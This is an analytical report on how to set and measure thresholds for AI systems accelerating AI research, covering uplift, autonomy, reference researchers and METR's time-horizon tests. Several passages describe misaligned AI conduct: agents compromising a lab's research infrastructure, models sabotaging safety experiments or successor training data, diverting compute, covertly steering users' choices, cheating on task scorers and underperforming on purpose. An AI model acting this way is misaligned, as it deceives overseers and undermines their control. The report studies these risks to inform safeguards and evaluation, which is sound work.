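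The study is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 took part, ten of them through professional connections or recommendations, so people who already worried about the subject may be overrepresented. Some of the participants' doubts are also out of date. One PhD student thought that current language models could not produce groundbreaking ideas, but in 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 coordinated agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The student may still be right about research taste, because a computer can check a proof, while AI research has no comparable test for whether a direction is promising.

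### People still choose the direction and can stop

People at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to pause or release a model. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. If people keep this control, the only effect of faster research might be that they reach their chosen goals sooner.

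But stopping work on one model does not necessarily slow research. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking ability. Over the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. Total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. The July pause followed a specific incident, whereas a gradual acceleration may never produce a moment when stopping seems urgent. A threshold is useful partly because it creates such a moment.

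Competition makes it harder for a laboratory to stop. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads but achieve much less than a pause that several laboratories could verify. People may also approve decisions an AI has effectively made for them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting, though some would have chosen it anyway.

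Human direction reduces the risk from a model with goals of its own. It protects much less against the danger of research moving too fast, because the people in charge may want that speed.

### Computing power limits experiments

A model that writes code instantly cannot make a three-month training run finish sooner. Compute came up as a limit in 11 of the 25 interviews. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than companies do today.

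This is a good reason to expect less progress from a given uplift, but the table above already holds compute for experiments fixed, and the pace still doubles before full automation. Agents can also help a laboratory waste less compute. OpenAI's staff say agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers with broken experiments.

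The direct evidence is harder to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown, which could explain some of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, though redactions in METR's assessment make this hard to check.

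A shortage of compute would also slow a fully autonomous model, so it is a reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth but not to prefer an autonomy trigger to an uplift trigger.

### Safety researchers get faster too

In one experiment, Anthropic gave AI agents the open safety problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If safety research depends more on labour and less on compute than other AI research, uplift could help it most. Restricting the use of models at an early threshold might then delay the work that makes later models safe.

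However, people had chosen this problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Much safety work has no reliable score. Chan and colleagues point out that a model may hide its misbehaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether safety is improving. Safety research may therefore speed up less than capabilities research, which has clearer tests.

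A speedup can be dangerous even if it helps safety and capabilities research equally. If both doubled in speed, safety results would still arrive in the same order relative to new capabilities, but governments and other institutions would have half as long to respond.

Outsiders also know little about how companies divide the gains. METR had planned to verify how much compute Anthropic devoted to safety, but the check was dropped partway through the assessment, according to Pistillo and colleagues. An uplift trigger should require the developer to show that safety work is getting its share of the gains, rather than ban using the model for research, because the uplift may also benefit safety.

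### Most uplift is ordinary productivity

Compilers and search engines made AI researchers more productive, and nobody asked for special safeguards. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that developers might automate AI research and find that it was not "that big of a deal", in which case a fixed limit would have needlessly held back useful progress. Anthropic also expected staff uplift to have a limited effect, estimating that doubling overall progress would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported.

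Redwood Research disputes Anthropic's figure of 40. It guesses that an uplift of about 5 would double the pace of progress, and estimates that another group's forecasting model implies around 8. Even if Anthropic were right, a fourfold uplift would matter, because it would still make progress about 1.3 times as fast. This result comes from adjusting Redwood Research's conversion so that an uplift of 40 doubles the pace. METR's later estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic also fits the lower figures better.

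The objection is right about small gains. With Redwood Research's constants, an uplift between 1.4 and 2, a plausible reading of OpenAI's High level, makes overall progress only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Crossing an early threshold also does not necessarily mean immediate danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. A low uplift trigger should therefore lead to closer measurement and better review, while a halt would need stronger grounds.

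### Dangers that depend mainly on autonomy

A misaligned model could sabotage research by falsifying a safety experiment, slipping bugs into code or corrupting the data that trains its successor. It could also use the company's computers for its own projects. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation of models passes its faults on to a more capable one. All of this is much harder for a model that answers questions than for one that runs a whole project unsupervised.

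Clymer and colleagues nevertheless place these dangers at a threshold that a laboratory could reach through uplift alone. A laboratory crosses it when losing its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If halving the staff would halve output, agents that more than double output are enough to cross the threshold, even if people supervise every agent. The risk of sabotage depends more directly on how much agents do unsupervised and what they can access. Both can grow well before a model could replace the staff, so a developer needs to track them separately from uplift.

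Research that nobody understands becomes a serious danger when models choose the questions as well as doing the work. People who set the goal can at least compare the result with what they asked for, but if a model sets the goal, they may not know what it is trying to achieve or why. OpenAI's records suggest that models were still some way from choosing the questions in August 2026, when high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. But people can start to lose their understanding of the research before then, if busy researchers accept code they have not understood.

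For a handful of people to hold control, a model must also be able to replace most of the staff. A company that needs 1,000 researchers depends on their willingness to work, and they can object, resign or tell outsiders what is happening. Uplift leaves this check in place as long as the researchers remain necessary, but full autonomy removes it. One company can gain power over others before full autonomy, because a laboratory whose researchers work three times as fast may build a lead that others cannot close.

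Theft is dangerous even if a model can only help experts, though such a model is most useful to a state or company that already has them. An autonomous research model would also be valuable to a thief with no research staff, because it could keep improving itself or other models.

### Safeguards for each trigger

| Danger | Trigger | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cannot adapt in time | Uplift | Prompt reports on internal models and the pace of research |
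| Review falls behind output | Uplift | Tests with planted flaws, and slower acceptance of AI-written work when reviewers miss too many |
| Safety research falls behind | Uplift | A reserved share of compute and staff time |
| Theft by a group with its own experts | Uplift | Protection of the model against well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage or misuse of compute by a model | Autonomy | Tight permissions, and monitoring that the model cannot disable |
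| Research that nobody follows | Autonomy | No major training run or release until people can explain the work behind it |
| Control by a handful of people | Autonomy | Several people's approval for major decisions, including some from outside the company |

The uplift safeguards mostly provide information and protect time for checking. They remain useful even if the trigger turns out to be too early, since a false alarm means some extra reporting and somewhat slower work. Field and colleagues found researchers divided over "red lines", limits that should set off a major response by developers or governments, but almost all of them favoured transparency. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates compute. Governments need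 more detail than the public, and they need it before a model's release, because by the time of release, internal use may already have sped up work on the next model.

The autonomy safeguards are more burdensome because they restrict what models and their owners may do. It makes sense to require them when a model could cause harm without many people's cooperation. Anthropic's current commitments are uneven. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic will describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices at the sabotage threshold, while at the automated R&D threshold it commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap. A goal can motivate a company to build a safeguard, but it gives no protection if the model arrives before the safeguard is built.

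Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. In the worked example, full automation arrives about 16 months after the model begins to speed up 30% of the work. A developer that expects a similar pace should start building the autonomy safeguards even before it reaches the uplift trigger, and use that trigger to check whether the safeguards will be ready in time.

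## Choosing the researcher used for comparison

The same model can double one researcher's speed and barely help another, so an uplift threshold of 2 is ambiguous unless it specifies whose speed must double. Autonomy thresholds have the same problem, because a model that can do a new graduate's job may be far from able to do the supervisor's job. Both kinds of threshold therefore need a reference researcher, the person or team used as the standard.

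OpenAI defines the person used for comparison more precisely for biology than for AI research. Its High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. Its High threshold for self-improvement refers to a "mid-career" engineer but doesn't specify what that engineer can do.

### An invented example with three researchers

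Suppose three researchers each do the same task, or one equally hard, with and without a model. All the figures are invented.

| Researcher | Hours without the model | Hours with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Mid-career | 8 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Senior | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Total | 26 | 8.8 | 3.0 |

The senior researcher gains little because explaining the task to the model and checking the result takes almost as long as doing the work. If the threshold is an uplift of 2, the laboratory has crossed it when the reference is the junior or mid-career researcher, but not the senior one. If the threshold is 3, only the junior researcher's result crosses it, because the mid-career researcher's unrounded figure for total time is 2.95.

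The total depends heavily on the junior, who accounts for 12 of the 17.2 hours saved. It also assumes that each person does exactly one task. If all three spent an eight-hour day on such tasks, they would finish half a task, one task and four tasks without the model, or 5.5 in total, and about 9.1 with it. The laboratory's output would be only 1.7 times as high, below a threshold of 2, because the senior researcher, who finishes four of the 5.5 tasks without the model, gains least from it.

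The choice of researcher also affects autonomy comparisons. If the model can finish the task alone in five hours, it is faster than the junior and mid-career researchers working without AI, but slower than all three researchers when they can use the model. A threshold that requires a model to match a researcher must therefore specify which tools the researcher has.

### Whom the model has to match

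| Reference researcher | What is easy to test | What it misses | When a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level researcher | Short, well-specified tasks that many people can do for comparison | Choosing problems and judging results | First |
| Mid-career engineer | Software projects of several days, scored by running the code | Research judgement | Early |
| Top expert | Single hard problems with a checkable answer | Acceleration from models that help people but can't beat the best of them | Late, but sooner where a computer can check the answer |
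| Any one team | Work already on the team's list, compared with its past output | Work that crosses teams, and large gains that still leave one person necessary | Early for a team with narrow work, late if every team counts |
| Whole research staff | Only failure, since one essential job that the model can't do is enough to rule it out | Most of the acceleration before full automation | Last |

An entry-level standard gives the earliest warning, but only if assessors agree on what an entry-level researcher does. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 did not initially call this unlikely. Anthropic followed up and concluded that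 they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. If colleagues at one company understand the job differently, outside evaluators probably will too. A list of 20 tasks that recent recruits completed, with the time each took, would be a clearer standard than a job title.

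Models will match a mid-career engineer sooner than a mid-career researcher, because AI has helped more with engineering than with the rest of research. Redwood Research guessed that AI had made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast overall and about 1.75 times as fast at research engineering. A test that uses only engineers will therefore tend to overstate the speedup for the whole laboratory.

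OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to help every researcher as much as a good engineering assistant would, which is easier than doing the engineer's whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated High for self-improvement the same month. The two findings are compatible, because a model can give researchers that much help and still be a poor employee. OpenAI could quantify its standard by lending human engineers to some of its researchers for a month and measuring how much more those researchers got done.

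Top experts are scarce and expensive, so evaluators seldom have enough of them to compare a model with. METR (2026) found in July that most of the good benchmarks for improving AI training algorithms reported either no human result or only what people achieved in eight or 40 hours. An expert's results from their first 40 hours on an unfamiliar problem are weak evidence of what the same person could do in six months on a problem of their own. The benchmark problems are also often simpler than research at the leading companies, so a model could beat experts on them and still be unable to improve an algorithm that specialists had refined for years. Anyone who claims that a model beats top experts should therefore specify the problem, the time allowed and how long the experts had worked on similar problems.

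Comparing a model with a whole team is closer to how research is organised, but it can miss a very large gain. If a team of ten has ten different jobs and a model can do nine of them, the model can't replace the team, even though the company now needs only one person. The difficulty of the standard also depends on the team's size and quality. According to Business Today (2026), version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams", which is much harder to meet than a standard based on a small team with repetitive work. A developer that wants an early warning should list its teams and set the threshold at the point where a model can replace any one of them.

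A whole-staff standard takes effect late, as events at Anthropic show. In observations from September 2026, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D. In a later assessment of an early version of the same model, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from that assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A developer would also struggle to confirm that a model had met a whole-staff standard, because no company will stop its researchers' work for three months to test this.

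### Whose uplift counts

An uplift threshold also has to specify how to combine different people's gains. The median gain is a natural choice because a few extreme results can't move it much. In the example, the median uplift is 2.7. But the median can stay low while a minority of the staff speeds up enormously, which could well happen where AI use is as uneven as at OpenAI.

The heaviest AI users can show what their colleagues will gain by adopting the same habits, but they can also mislead evaluators because they were different to begin with. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), a study from a company that sells software for measuring developers' work, lists several ways heavy AI users differ from other developers. Part of their extra output would therefore exist without AI. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing the same people with and without the model,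 though the result still may not apply to everyone else.

Even among heavy users, whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on whether uplift is measured by the mean or the median. In *wunan's shortform*, the forum user wunan quotes a summary of what Anthropic reported for its earlier model Claude Opus 4.5. Among power users, the median self-reported uplift was 2 and the mean was more than 3, so the model would have crossed a threshold of 2.5 only if the mean were used.

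The few people who choose the laboratory's projects and approve its large training runs affect everyone's work, so hours saved are a poor measure of their uplift. If a model helps a research director avoid one failed three-month training run, the laboratory gains far more than the director's time. If the model doesn't help these people, they can hold everyone else up. Suppose the senior researcher in the example must spend an hour reviewing each task the other two finish. Without the model, reviews take 1.5 hours of the day and the team finishes 4.75 tasks. With it, reviews take about 4.7 hours and the team finishes 6.5 tasks, an uplift of 1.4 compared with 1.7 without reviews.

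The median is the best single figure for typical staff. A developer should also report the figure for the heaviest tenth of AI users as an early warning, and separately measure how long work waits for senior people. Managers may be better placed than individual researchers to judge the combined effect. After surveying 349 technical workers about their use of AI, METR (2026) recommended that companies ask managers or productivity researchers rather than individual contributors.

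### How gains vary with skill

In the example, the least skilled person gains most, as less experienced developers did in early field experiments. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues gave some of 4,867 software developers an AI coding assistant, which raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing gains of 21–40% for junior developers and 7–16% for senior ones. The assistant Cui and colleagues studied suggested code as people typed, which plausibly helps most when someone doesn't yet know what to type.

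Later evidence is mixed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through several generations of tools, including autonomous agents. The less active developers gained more, although the most active also gained substantially. Less active developers are not necessarily less skilled, since an expert who spends most of the week in meetings also writes little code. The size of the gain also depended on how output was measured. All the tools together raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

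However, a study of about 170,000 developers by Daniotti and colleagues in *Science* found that the gains from AI went almost entirely to experienced developers, according to Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026). Inexperienced developers used AI more, in 37% of their code compared with 27% for experienced developers, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. How much people use AI is therefore a poor guide to how much they gain. Skilled developers don't always benefit, either. For the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR deliberately chose highly skilled developers, whom earlier research had largely neglected, and AI made them 19% slower.

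Agents may benefit users with a different kind of skill than earlier assistants did. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and the record contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users of intermediate or higher expertise did so in 28–33%. Most of the difference was between novices and intermediates, so a working knowledge of the subject brought most of the benefit. The agent also took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with five per instruction from a novice.

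Expertise here meant understanding the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. In sessions that produced code, people from other professions succeeded almost as often as software engineers. For AI research, this suggests grouping participants by knowledge of the specific problem as well as job title.

However, these success rates don't measure uplift, because a novice who could have done nothing without the agent may gain more from succeeding 15% of the time than an expert who would have succeeded anyway. Claude also judged both users' expertise and their success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session could have made its user look more expert.

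Experience with the tools seems to matter too. In METR's survey, people who used AI more or had used it for longer reported larger gains. The respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months, so many were probably still learning. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), habitual AI users felt clearly more productive with an assistant on one of two programming tasks. But these self-reports are weak evidence of actual gains. METR's own staff, who knew that people tend to overestimate the gains, reported the smallest gains in its survey. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, also found that studies of perceived productivity gave more positive results than objective measurements. It found that researchers were inconsistent in accounting for developers' experience and familiarity with the tools, which may be one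 reason the findings on skill conflict.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from software development, where running the code often shows whether the work succeeded. The difference between junior and senior researchers could be larger or reversed when they are choosing an experiment. An evaluator should therefore test researchers from at least two skill levels, give everyone time to learn the tool, and report the results for each level before combining them.

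### Why the baseline moves

Researchers trained with AI will differ from those trained before it. Suppose a researcher trained with AI replaces the mid-career researcher in the example, who took eight hours without the model. The replacement takes 12 hours without the model and three with it. The measured uplift rises from 2.7 to 4, although the model is the same and the laboratory is no faster. The higher figure correctly measures how much the laboratory now depends on AI, but it overstates how much faster the laboratory works than it used to.

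People can also become harder to recruit for the comparison. METR (2026) had selection and compliance problems in its study of developers. The developers least willing to work without AI may be the ones who gain most from it.

Entry-level work changes because companies stop giving people the tasks that models do well. A junior researcher who once cleaned datasets may now supervise agents that clean them. If a threshold requires a model to do the job of a *current* entry-level researcher, models could improve for years without reaching it, because that job increasingly consists of whatever they still do badly. A fixed description of the job in 2024 avoids this problem, but becomes less informative as fewer people do that job.

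The mix of work can shift within months. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. An evaluator who was still using tasks chosen from the October mix in April would have given debugging too much weight.

### Three kinds of baseline

A baseline from a fixed date, such as researchers as they worked in 2024, keeps small gains from going unnoticed as they accumulate. It also suits a threshold based on how much the pace of research has changed since that date. But the comparison gets harder to measure every year, because newer researchers, such as anyone who joined OpenAI in 2026, have no earlier work there to compare against.

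Companies can fall back on old records, but these need interpretation. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before and that standard economic models apply. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Epoch AI studied the engineers behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and treats its estimate of the time they saved as an upper bound, because without AI they would not have built everything they did. Some work has no earlier counterpart. Companies now use models to generate training data and grade other models' answers on a scale that people could never match, so a threshold that uses a past date as its baseline should specify whether this work counts as uplift.

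Using the previous model as the baseline makes trials easier to run, because nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Claude Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast as people using Claude Opus 4.6. But a fixed limit on the speedup from each new model can miss a large total increase. If three releases in a row each make researchers 1.3 times as fast as the release before, none comes near a threshold of 2, yet together they make researchers 2.2 times as fast. A developer has to multiply the speedups to get the total, which is reliable only if the people and tasks stay comparable. Errors also multiply, so if each trial overstates the speedup by 10%, the combined estimate is 2.9 instead of 2.2.

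Recorded human completion times let an evaluator compare a new model with people who worked without AI, without recruiting such people again. They suit autonomy tests best, since evaluators can give a model the same tasks and check which ones it completes. They can also support an uplift estimate if current staff do the tasks with AI. However, the tasks can't show which model is better once models can complete all of them, and models may have seen published solutions in training. The people timed may also have been slower than a laboratory's own staff, for example because they didn't know the codebase, and the comparison would then exaggerate the uplift.

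The dated baseline is the best of the three for an uplift threshold. Developers can use trials against the previous model to update the estimate and recorded times to check it. A developer can make this easier by timing its staff now on a private set of research tasks, with and without AI, and noting each person's experience and tools. It should also keep the current model available for later comparisons, because it can't recreate today's working conditions once its staff and their work have changed.

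## Testing what a model can do without human help

To test a model against an autonomy threshold, an evaluator gives it research tasks to do alone and compares the results with what people achieve. The evaluator chooses the tasks, times people on them, runs the model, scores its work, checks for cheating, and then argues from the results to whether the model could do a researcher's job. The last step is the weakest, because most of the tasks are already specified, while much of a researcher's job is deciding what to do.

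### From choosing tasks to checking for cheating

METR's time-horizon test is the best-known example. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how version 1.1 works. METR wrote 228 software tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, each with instructions and a program that scores the answer. Software engineers made timed attempts at the tasks, usually about four per task. METR set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average does. If three engineers succeed in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, so an expert supplied the length.

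The model gets the same instructions and works alone. Evaluators run it several times on each task, because it may succeed once and fail the next time. A task that takes a person eight hours counts as an eight-hour task, even if the model finishes in 20 minutes. The model's computing budget and the software around it can change the score considerably, so evaluators need to report both.

Automatic scoring makes thousands of runs practical, but it limits the test to tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR itself listed other differences from real work, which Witkin quotes at length in *Against the METR graph*. The tasks involve no other people or agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment changes little unless the model changes it.

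A model can also pass the scoring program without doing the task, for example by finding a stored answer, so someone has to check the successful runs. If a model passes 60 of 100 runs but cheated in 12 of them, its success rate falls from 60% to 48%. A model can also fail on purpose, which makes it look less capable than it is. METR used an AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

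Memorised answers also inflate scores, and they are harder to spot because the model's work looks legitimate. Witkin traced 35 families of related tasks in METR's original test and found that 11 had public solutions, which models had probably seen in training.

### How success rates become a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, because that time is a good predictor of whether a model will succeed. In 2025, METR found that models often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) therefore proposed the 50% time horizon, the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

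Let *p* be the model's chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes. METR's original method fits this curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and the left side falls by β each time the task length doubles. A computer finds the α and β that best match the model's successes and failures, giving less weight to large families of similar tasks. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

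A hypothetical model with α = 4.45 and β = 0.5 has a 50% horizon of about eight hours. Its chance of success is 82% on a one-hour task and 18% on a 64-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only 70 minutes, and its 99% horizon is under a minute.

Nobody could therefore rely on this model to complete eight-hour tasks unsupervised. But the 50% figure is still relevant to a safety threshold, because a company can run a model many times and keep the best result. If a model has a 50% chance of completing a task, four independent attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, since a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, and someone has to recognise the successful attempt.

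Nguyen and Fithian found that the straight-line relationship in the formula does not hold for tasks that take two to 30 minutes, which are all about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore increase its horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed that range long ago. But if there is also a range of tasks that take weeks and are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could produce a huge jump in the horizon, and evaluators have too few long tasks to rule this out.

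### How far to trust the human times

Witkin argues that METR overestimates how long tasks take humans. The engineers it timed came mainly from its staff's professional networks and had little prior experience with the tasks. They earned $50–$100 an hour, so they made more by working slowly unless they won a bonus for speed. When METR compared outsiders with its own engineers on problems from its own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast.

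If that gap applied to every task, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours of an insider's time, which is the relevant measure for a threshold that refers to a company's own researchers. The gap is probably smaller on tasks that don't depend on knowing a particular codebase, which would make Witkin's range closer to a worst case.

Other errors have the opposite effect. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that half the people fail looks easier than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate was much more stable, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could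 still be wrong if METR used stronger engineers for its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

A reliable growth rate is useful for forecasting, but applying a threshold also requires an accurate estimate of the horizon itself. If horizons double every four months, an 18-fold error, the top of Witkin's range, shifts the date at which a model crosses a fixed threshold by almost 17 months.

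### Why recent models have outrun the tasks

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

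The intervals widen because measuring a horizon accurately requires tasks that the model often fails. Suppose a test's 11 longest tasks each take people 16 hours. With the slope from the earlier example, a model that passes eight of them has a horizon of about 60 hours, one that passes nine has about 130, and one that passes ten has about 390. Two lucky runs can therefore multiply the estimate by six. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses, so the estimates are least reliable for the best current models.

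METR first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, but they have since been doubling about every four months. Projecting the faster trend forward from 16 hours in March gives about 64 hours for the best models in November, assuming the pace held. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may have to skip some releases because its capacity is limited.

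In November METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer, including more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains part of the difficulty. It reports that progress continues exponentially where a computer can check the answer, but that models remain weaker where success depends on judgement.

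In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, so a model could evidently clear the bar without producing a design the researchers wanted to use. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

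Hard-to-verify tasks are slow and expensive to grade, and experts may disagree about the grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish. Evaluators can therefore measure what models already do well more precisely than what they might still be unable to do, and a threshold for replacing researchers depends on the latter.

The two kinds may not improve at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models on such problems by rewarding correct answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may be slower.

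Records of real work also suggest that benchmark horizons are too long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style horizons for recent models and compared them with the companies' own data. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores on a general capability index into horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Even if the true gap is a tenth as large, a developer shouldn't compare a threshold for real research directly with a benchmark horizon.

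### METR's tests of Anthropic's models in 2026

When a model's horizon was short, METR could argue that the risk was low because research projects take much longer. The top of its range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was under six hours, and it judged the model a low-risk improvement. By June 2026 that argument no longer worked. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to base that judgment more on the kinds of mistakes the model made and on information from Anthropic.

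METR then tested Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and the table gives the month it published each summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos is the version of the company's strongest model with looser safeguards, for vetted users, and Fable is the generally available version.

| Model | Access and information | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | API access and a little information from Anthropic | 38 hard software tasks and one open-ended research task | Solved some tasks that no public model had, but probably can't automate projects of several weeks |
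| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Ten business days of API access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Open-ended research and report writing, Budget NanoGPT, conceptual reasoning | Consistent with Anthropic's view that the model was well below its researchers |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | Ten business days of API access | Five tasks, including Budget NanoGPT and conceptual reasoning | "Borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, in METR's November update |
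| Mythos 5.2 (November) | API access, a questionnaire and an interview | Budget NanoGPT, among others | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to fully automate AI R&D |

Budget NanoGPT is a constrained version of a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model to a target error rate as fast as they can on eight H100 chips, a type of AI processor. Budget NanoGPT resembles real work on training methods. Its score has no pass mark, so it can still distinguish between models that would all pass an ordinary test. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports results from a related contest, covering 153 runs by 18 models working alone. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap the company tracked, while Opus 5 closed 53.6% and Grok 4.5 closed 24.6%.

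The contest is also unusually well documented. By March 2026 it had 77 public records, with code, descriptions and sources, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, which summarises an analysis by METR. A model may have learned from those records in training, and during the contest it never has to decide what to improve or how to recognise an improvement. A strong result is therefore good evidence that the model can optimise a training run, but weak evidence that it could run a research programme.

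METR's other tasks cover some of what the contest leaves out. The conceptual reasoning test uses a set of arguments that people have rated. Sunlight, the research task given to Mythos 5.1, requires the model to investigate a topic and write a report. On similar research work, Mythos 5 had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It had also occasionally misread nuanced instructions in the harder software tasks.

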